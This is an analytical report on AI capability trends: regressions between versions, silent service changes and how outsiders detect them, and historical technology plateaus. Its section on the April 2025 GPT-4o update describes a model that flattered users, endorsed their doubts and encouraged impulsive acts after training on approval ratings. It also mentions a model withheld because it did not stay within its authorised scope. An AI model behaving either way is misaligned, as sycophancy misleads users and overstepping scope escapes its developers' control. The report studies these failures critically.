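These shares have a smaller denominator than Xu and Wu's because they exclude every item the old model got wrong. They also count items that the old model got right by guessing and the new one got wrong. On GPQA, the models scored close to the 25% they would get by guessing among four options. If both models guess independently, the new one will miss, on average, 75% of the items the old one got right, even though it has lost no ability.

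Even the change in average score can depend on the method. Cacioli found that the MMLU-Pro average rose 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1. Sheng and Lu, who asked the models for an immediate answer and used a different selection of questions, found that it fell 0.6 points.

On multiple-choice questions, the most useful sign that the new model had lost a correct answer was its own low confidence. A sign's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen retained one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when it was already known which questions the old model had answered correctly, and 0.59 to 0.63 when it was not.

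Confidence worked less well for programming, where a fluent program can fail because of one mistake. Comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often helped with both programming and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely worked better than using the best one.

The practical benefit was small. Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three cases where they had already seen which sign worked, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The one gain, about three problems, came from a programming test of at most 164. The old model also fails on questions the new one can now answer, which cancels much of the benefit. For now, users have to test an update on their own tasks.

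### Models that developers withhold

Public comparisons include only the models that developers choose to release, so they understate how often a new model is worse than the one before. Suppose a developer trains ten successors in turn, three of them worse than the model before, and releases only the other seven. The public record then shows seven improvements and no declines, with longer gaps between some releases.

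Selection also exaggerates small gains, as it does when a team publishes only the highest-scoring of several equally good designs. Suppose new models are no better than their predecessors, and 15% of the answers change each time on a test of 1,000 questions. About half of the models will score higher by chance, by an average of about one percentage point. If the developer releases only those, published scores will rise without any real progress.

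Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro may be an example of a hidden dip. *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that Google shelved the model, while its cheaper Flash line went on to version 3.8. If Gemini 3.5 Pro fell short of Google's expectations, the released versions don't show it. Without published scores, outsiders cannot tell whether it was worse than its predecessor or too small an improvement to release.

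According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a failure of alignment, or of keeping to what the developer intended, and doesn't imply lower capability. Withholding a model for this reason can make public progress look slower than it is, whereas progress looks steadier when a developer withholds a weak model.

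Developers can screen out only the declines they measure. If they compare average scores on well-known benchmarks, they will remove most declines in those averages but leave many on individual questions and unusual tasks. Sol improved on most public tests but did worse on private office tasks, which fits this pattern. Xu and Wu cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who acknowledged that before launching Sol his team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases of much higher usage. He was talking about how quickly customers used up their quotas, but developers can miss losses on a minority of tasks in the same way.

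## Quality declines in deployed services

Users can get worse answers from an AI service even when the developer hasn't released a new generation of model. The developer may have retrained the model under the same name, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The weights may also stay the same while a fault or a poor setting affects the harness or the serving system, the software and hardware that run the model for users. Users may also perceive a decline when nothing has changed except their expectations. Only new weights can change what the model itself can do, so many complaints about declining services are not evidence about the path of AI capability.

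### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In mid-2023 many users suspected that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of the model that OpenAI offered to programmers. The first version of the study tested whether each snapshot could tell if 500 numbers were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

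But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers instead. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could really test for primes and that OpenAI's fine-tuning had only changed the default guess, which they considered a change in behaviour rather than capability.

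Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing. This result seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's, perhaps because the two teams chose their composites differently. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000. In that range, about 67% of composites are even or end in 5. A model that recognised those and labelled every other number prime would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The March score is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes in general.

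Most of the decline came from a change in how the model answered. The prompts told it to reason step by step, but the June version usually gave only the answer, and its average reply on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters to four. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts without that instruction, and ran the same comparison on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

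| Task | Told to reason step by step | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite | No | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | Yes | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | No | 27.0% | 32.0% |

Without the instruction, accuracy fell by only 9 points on primes and rose by 5 on happy numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a talk that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. That is plausible here, but no prompt in these experiments got the June version to reason and brought its scores back to March levels.

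The programming result has a similar explanation. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% of the March version's. In a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia, by contrast, correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often replied in a form that the program couldn't read.

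A fall from 86.6% to 82.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam is harder to attribute to format. But the fall is small, and GPT-3.5 improved on both number tasks over the same months, so the study does not show a general decline. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its metrics had improved. It had not published benchmark results for every update, so outsiders do not know which checks failed to detect these changes. The change also had a lasting effect on developers, because OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months and developers then had to move to a newer one.

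The June version was worse for a business whose software needed bare code or written reasoning, regardless of what the model could have done with another prompt. The study is much weaker evidence about the model's capability.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a sycophantic one. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The sycophantic version was therefore in use for four or five days, in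 a service with 500 million weekly users.

This fault came from post-training, unlike Anthropic's later ones. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

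Before launch, the update's results on fixed datasets generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used as a reward. Training a model to win approval should raise its approval ratings whether or not its advice improves.

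Of these cases, this is the clearest example of new weights making a service worse, but the decline was in the model's behavior. OpenAI reported no loss in mathematics or coding. Sycophancy can still make answers less accurate when the model agrees with a mistaken user. A test in which users state wrong opinions might therefore have shown a drop in accuracy that ordinary questions did not.

### Anthropic's serving and harness faults

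Anthropic has traced two waves of complaints to six changes, none of which altered a model's weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the first three, which affected the serving system. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the other three, which affected products including Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

| Period | What changed | What users met |
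|---|---|---|
| 5 August to mid-September 2025 | A routing error sent requests to servers meant for much longer texts | Worse answers |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Engineers misconfigured some servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| Late August to 12 September 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | Answers that sometimes skipped the likeliest token |
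| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Less intelligent answers |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of replies | Worse code |

The compiler bug shows how an attempted repair can make a service worse. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had switched others to 32 bits. The mismatched steps could produce different results for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. This bug was in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, and it gave completely wrong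 results. It occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those answers had been wrong, the model's overall accuracy would have fallen by less than a percentage point. After Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Their later messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people had persistently bad service while others noticed nothing.

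Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, has engineers try out changes, and deploys them to a small group first, but none of this caught the bugs. The company said its evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month, when they had become more frequent. It has since promised to test its live systems continuously.

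In 2026 Anthropic tested each of the three changes before making it, and in one case the tests showed a drop in quality. Medium effort scored slightly lower than high effort in internal evaluations, but it was much faster, and Anthropic made it the default because it judged the speed worth the lower scores. Users disagreed, though most kept the default even though they could have switched back to high effort. Anthropic reversed the decision after five weeks.

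The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code keep deleting it for the rest of the session, so the model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. The bug arose only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the company's attempts to reproduce it.

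The third change added a prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed the prompt's lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

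These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. By Anthropic's account, the same models were giving worse results in one product while working normally elsewhere, which is good evidence that their abilities had not changed. The account comes from the company whose service failed, and outsiders can't check its claim that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. But Anthropic gave specific dates and versions, and admitted mistakes that users could not have proved.

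Serving and harness faults can still distort the record of capability if someone runs a benchmark through the affected service. Opus 4.6, tested in Claude Code at the default setting, would have scored lower in March than in February. A researcher who did not know the default had changed could have reported the lower score as a regression in the model.

### When users' expectations change

Complaints can also increase when a service has not changed. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, was sceptical of claims that GPT-4 had got worse and thought it more likely that people were noticing its flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes, so developers could not check their impressions against a record of changes.

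The explanation is plausible because people tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from 10% to 40% of a user's work, the failure rate rises from 14% to 26% even though the model hasn't changed. To rule this out, a tester has to repeat old tasks, ideally with the repeated sampling and paired comparisons used to detect regressions between model versions.

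Companies shouldn't dismiss such complaints either. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, but its investigations showed that users were right. These two cases don't show how often users are right in general, because companies have little reason to publish a post-mortem when an investigation finds nothing.

### How outsiders detect silent changes

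The most direct way to check whether a service's performance has fallen is to give it the same test every day, but this is expensive. The DailyBench project ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Cheaper methods ask only whether the outputs have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect two sets of answers to the same prompts, for example from a company's API and from a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

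(average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 · (average similarity between the sets)

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two sets, as Xu and Wu did with model versions, shows how large the result can get by chance. Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which they had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text.

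They also tested 31 endpoints (services that each offer a particular model) run by nine companies, all using Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At the stricter 1% false-alarm rate used here, chance alone would flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. These differences don't necessarily mean that quality declined. Their size accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far programming accuracy differed.

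The detection rate also depends heavily on the model and the kind of change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that, in most cases, the same test detected compressed copies of smaller models only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. Differences in the software running the model could also produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method meant to be harder for a dishonest provider to evade. For each prompt, it ranks one answer from the service among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Because the method requires a trusted copy, it suits models whose weights are public.

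Token probabilities make monitoring much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors send a service the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it reports for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages over many of them. They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models. The detection score below is the probability that a method ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance).

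| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The lead over algebra questions is within the overall score's margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large. The score does not measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on how large a difference the tester chooses to count as a change.

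The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They set a high threshold, but they could not measure how many of the suspected changes were false alarms because they did not know when providers had changed something. All but three of the suspected changes affected models with public weights. The researchers found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

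Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, reported token probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. With random sampling switched off, small numerical fluctuations make the model sometimes produce one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always produces the same token.

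One such prompt is not enough, because a model that is equally likely to give either token will return the same one on all three requests 25% of the time, which looks like a broken tie. With five independent prompts, this happens on all five only about 0.1% of the time. In laboratory tests, five prompts with three requests each gave a detection score of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only outputs scored 0.61 at the same price.

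Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion, which was quite possibly better.

Neither method alone can show whether a change improved or worsened the service, or whether it came from new weights or new serving software. Both are also poorly suited to the faults that Anthropic described. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have had about a one in six chance of reaching a wrong server on a given day. A monitor of Anthropic's API would have missed the 2026 faults, because they were in Claude Code.

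## Plateaus and replacements in earlier technologies

Comparable measurements of language models go back only about seven years, but other technologies have records spanning decades or centuries. Those records often include long flat periods, many of which end. Cost trends usually continue, though forecasts based on them can be wrong by large factors. Some performance measures have almost stopped rising while the technology kept improving in other ways.

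### Why a technology might flatten

The management consultant Richard Foster argued in 1986 that a technology's performance follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly once engineers have learned the basics, and flattening as the technology matures. By then a successor has begun its own S-curve, often performing worse than the old technology at first and later overtaking it.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School explained why established firms often miss the change to a new technology. The successor is worse at first on the feature most customers care about, but it offers something else that a smaller group wants. For example, makers of cathode-ray monitors competed on resolution, while the first flat screens were more compact.

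Researchers disagree about why the old technology's progress levels off. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) lists several explanations. The technology may reach limits of scale or complexity, or engineers may run out of useful new ways to combine its parts. Developers may also abandon it for something newer. In that case the replacement causes the plateau, and the plateau is little evidence of how far the old technology could have gone.

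Gans and Kearney likewise treat the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depend on entrepreneurs' choices. A firm that explores in stages may stop early because it already earns money from the first version and has less to gain from replacing it.

### Long waits and sudden steps

Christensen (2018) complained that people still widely misunderstood his theory, and listed Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis among the researchers debating it. In 2005, Sood and Tellis tested the S-curve account on 14 technologies in four markets, including computer monitors and printers. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies crossed more than once or not at all.

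In later work, Sood and Tellis give the example of gas-discharge lighting. It stagnated for many years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge ahead again. Anyone who had identified its plateau as the top of an S-curve would have been wrong. (MiniMax's return from a hybrid to full attention is a smaller example of an older design regaining the lead.)

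Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which predicts how long a technology's performance will stay flat and how much it will then improve. They compared it with eight other models, including an exponential and three kinds of S-curve, using a combined 804 years of data on 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models. Steady exponential improvement, as in Moore's law, did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

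They also found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones. Technologies with long gaps between past improvements continued to improve in large steps, while those with many past improvements tended to improve in small, frequent steps. In markets with more competing technologies, improvements were smaller and further apart, perhaps because the available money and researchers were divided among more technologies.

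Any record of the best product so far will have some steps, because it can't change between launches. This could explain a flat year or two even if laboratory progress is smooth, but hardly a flat 20 years. By the standards of these older technologies, the flat year in METR's time horizons after GPT-4 was short and never strong evidence of a ceiling.

### How far cost trends can be extrapolated

Economists and physicists have tested trend forecasts most thoroughly on costs. A generalised version of Moore's law makes the cost *y* of one unit fall exponentially with time:

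*y* = *B* · e^(−*mt*)

Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, based on aircraft production, that cost depends instead on *x*, the total number of units ever made:

*y* = *B* · *x*^(−*w*)

Moore's law treats progress as a matter of time. In Wright's law, progress depends on experience, so it slows down if production does.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these and four other laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which scores each law on later data it was not fitted to, as Epoch AI did with growth curves. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

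Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. If production *x* grows like e^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *m* = *w* · *g*. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year and total production doubles every three years. A 27% fall in cost with each doubling of production describes the same trend equally well.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws also performed almost equally well in further hindcasts. When one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. We can therefore learn little from these records about what happens when effort stops growing. The same limit applies to AI, because training compute has grown exponentially for as long as the capability trends have existed.

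The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more flexible law that combines Moore's and Wright's. It fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between the remaining laws.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock:

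*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

where *y* now stands for the logarithm. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts all later costs and the trend continues from the new level. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, in units of the estimated yearly variance, is

( (*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3) ) · ( τ + τ²/*m* )

The τ comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/*m* from misjudging the trend itself. The square root gives a typical error in multiples of the yearly noise:

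| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 changes | Trend estimated from 33 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against more than 6,000 hindcasts. Errors grew with the horizon about as predicted, but the average squared error was roughly twice as large as predicted because years of faster or slower progress tend to cluster. After they allowed for this, the errors for transistors, chemicals, beer and solar panels all fitted the same pattern. Some trends broke during the period, but not sharply or often enough to make the forecasts useless.

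Technologies that improved faster also improved less predictably. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, with large yearly deviations, while the cost of American milk fell by about 2% a year, with very small ones.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where a technology had leapt ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

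(improvement since the last data point) / (past yearly rate) − (years since that point)

AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. For example, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least 10 years as substantial and those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value could not plausibly be a continuation of it.

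Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. Twelve, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Because the researchers looked for technologies likely to have jumped, they treat these shares as rough upper limits for technology in general. Large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

The choice of measure affected whether AI Impacts found a jump. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but no clear improvement in energy per dollar. Substantial jumps appeared in 13 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building, but in only two of the six measures that came closer to a product's whole purpose. Scores on a benchmark of one skill may therefore be more likely to jump than a model's general usefulness.

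The number and size of the jumps also depended on the assumed trend. Two measures of British warship size showed 17 jumps in total assuming linear or exponential growth, but none assuming hyperbolic growth. Changing the assumed trend reduced the steamship *Great Eastern*'s lead over it from about 400 years to 11 or 13 years.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a substantial jump. The rating of the best chess program rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current interest in deep learning, was less than ten years ahead of trend, but that comparison is weak because the contest had existed for only two years.

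In several cases, growth also changed speed around the time of a jump. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in reasoning models.

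AI Impacts did not count plateaus or losses, and most of its measures are records, which can't fall, but a few of its cases still include losses. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked in 1858 but failed within weeks, and messages went by ship again until 1866. Beauvais Cathedral was shorter than the all-time record, but it counted as a jump of over 100 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure then standing. This was possible only because the earlier record-holder no longer stood at its full height. A list of what exists now can reveal such losses, as can the release series for AI models.

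### Airspeed, clock speed and solar power

Airspeed comes closest to the textbook succession of S-curves. Propeller aircraft had almost stopped getting faster by the Second World War. In 1969 a heavily modified propeller plane beat a 30-year-old record for its class by reaching 483 miles per hour (mph), less than a quarter of the speed jets had reached by then. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Britain's Fairey Delta 2 jet had set an overall record of 1,132 mph on 10 March 1956, the first above 1,000 mph.

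AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* counts that flight as a jump equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, the only substantial jump between 1903 and 1976. Records had been rising by 16 mph a year, so the jump was about 300 mph. They then rose by an average of 129 mph a year, but growth later slowed. A jet reached 2,070 mph in 1965, and an American SR-71 reached 2,193 mph in 1976, a gain of only 11 mph a year. No crewed jet has officially flown faster since.

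*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the halt partly to the limits of the engines and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory support for anything faster. Two facts support the second reason. The rocket-powered X-15 had already flown at about 4,500 mph in 1967, which shows that crewed aircraft could go much faster. Only two supersonic airliners, Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144, have ever entered service. The record reflects the jets people chose to build, and they may have been able to build much faster ones.

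Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, stopped rising quickly for a more physical reason. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 ran at up to 16 megahertz, and the company's fastest desktop chip of 2004 ran at 3,800 megahertz, an increase of about eight doublings in 19 years. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6,000 megahertz, less than another doubling.

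The limit was heat. The power a chip uses when switching is roughly proportional to

*C* · *V*² · *f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. Smaller transistors had lower capacitance and worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise *f* without overheating the chip. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current.

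Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the additional ones to put several processors on each chip. In a test described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), researchers fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and all the actual counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their forecast range. But *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that the doubling time lengthened from one year to two, and it examines whether the growth consists of several phases.

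Clock speed and transistor counts on the same chips rose together for decades. A forecaster who extrapolated both trends in 2004 would have been badly wrong about clock speed but right about transistor counts. The pretraining loss and time horizons of OpenAI's models diverged similarly between 2023 and 2025.

Solar power is the opposite case. The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly projected that the amount of new solar capacity added each year would level off, but it kept growing, as Scott Alexander recounts in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports a similar bias in a 2021 comparison of cost forecasts for six energy technologies, in which both expert judgement and trend models tended to predict slower improvement than occurred.

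Farmer and Lafond found that the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, from $1,910 to $0.82 per watt of capacity in constant dollars. But solar costs rose for some years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, still extrapolated the long-term decline. They forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

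Nuclear power began at about the same time as solar, and its cost in the United States roughly doubled or tripled. For several decades, experts underestimated that cost by about a factor of three. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a lasting trend. Someone who knew in 1960 only that solar and nuclear power were both promising new energy sources could not have predicted which would become cheaper.

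### How much of this applies to AI

Famous examples are a poor guide to how often trends end. People remember airspeed because it stopped increasing and solar power because it kept improving, so either side of the debate about AI can choose a suitable precedent. The statistical collections are better, but they are also biased. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data on an unchanged unit, which left out technologies that failed early. Farmer and Lafond excluded the 13 technologies that weren't clearly improving, including nuclear power. Both studies therefore describe how established trends continue, which is relevant to AI only if its trend counts as established.

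These collections also measure the cost of making something, such as a watt of solar capacity, whereas the debate about AI is mainly about what models can do. Cost can be misleading when quality changes, as it did for televisions. The closest equivalent in AI to these cost measures would be the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

Researchers also usually choose a measure of progress after seeing which one mattered. In the 1990s, clock speed would have seemed a reasonable measure of progress in computing. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index may keep tracking progress in AI, as transistor counts did in computing, or they may stop tracking it, as clock speed did.

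The analogy is weaker still because engineers could estimate some physical limits of earlier technologies in advance, such as the top speed of a particular kind of jet engine or how much heat a chip can shed. AI time horizons have no known ceiling, so the history of aircraft can't help predict when they will reach one.

Replacing one approach with another could also cause a temporary plateau. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expected that switching to a different technical approach would disrupt progress for a while. He added that computing power would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the next approach could advance very quickly once it worked. The switch to reasoning models soon afterwards caused no such dip in the main indices. But those models kept the transformer and built on existing base models, so this was a much smaller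 change than replacing propellers with jets.

We can apply Farmer and Lafond's method to METR's horizons as a rough illustration. At the end of each March from 2019 to 2026, the best horizon was 2 seconds, 2 seconds, 9 seconds, 36 seconds, 4 minutes, 4 minutes, 56 minutes and 12 hours. It grew an average of 4.2-fold a year, with yearly noise of about 1.1 on a natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of three. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line relation between speed and noise would predict almost exactly this much noise, but the other curve they fitted would predict only about 0.65. AI is also well outside the range of their data.

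The method then forecasts a 17-fold rise by March 2028, to about 200 hours, with a typical error of a factor of eight. An error of that size in either direction gives a range of 25 to about 1,700 hours. In November 2026, models were reported to finish tasks of about a working week, which is already above the lower figure. The calculation mixes two versions of METR's tasks and uses only seven yearly changes, so the range is uncertain. It includes both a sharp slowdown and a further acceleration, and the record of other technologies does not support a much narrower forecast for AI two years ahead.

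## Causes that could sustain or stop progress, and what forecasters expect

Extrapolating AI trends produces a wide range of forecasts, partly because the method doesn't account for what drives progress. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and better software, and increasingly because AI systems help with the research. How long progress lasts depends on whether these inputs can keep growing and whether people choose to slow down.

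### Computing power and better software

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the inputs to AI progress are growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. The two effects multiply, and each time their product grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), a model's ECI score rises by roughly 6.5 points.

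These figures imply that compute adds 9 to 10 points a year and software adds 7. The total of 16 to 18 is close to the 14 to 16 points a year in Epoch AI's data. If training compute stopped growing while software improved at the same rate, progress would slow markedly but not plateau. The index would still rise by 7 points a year, and METR's time horizon would double about every eight months instead of every four.

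Software might not keep improving at that rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In 2024, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly contribute to a released model.

Money could also run short. The leading developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors pay for most of their spending. If investors lost confidence, compute could grow more slowly even without any technical obstacle.

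### How AI could speed up its own development

Better AI can do better research, which produces still better AI. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Which effect wins depends on

*r* = (growth rate of software efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

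Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, which produces *r* further doublings of efficiency. Each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is above one, and more time if *r* is below one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that doubling the research effort at any given moment would double the pace of progress.

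| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
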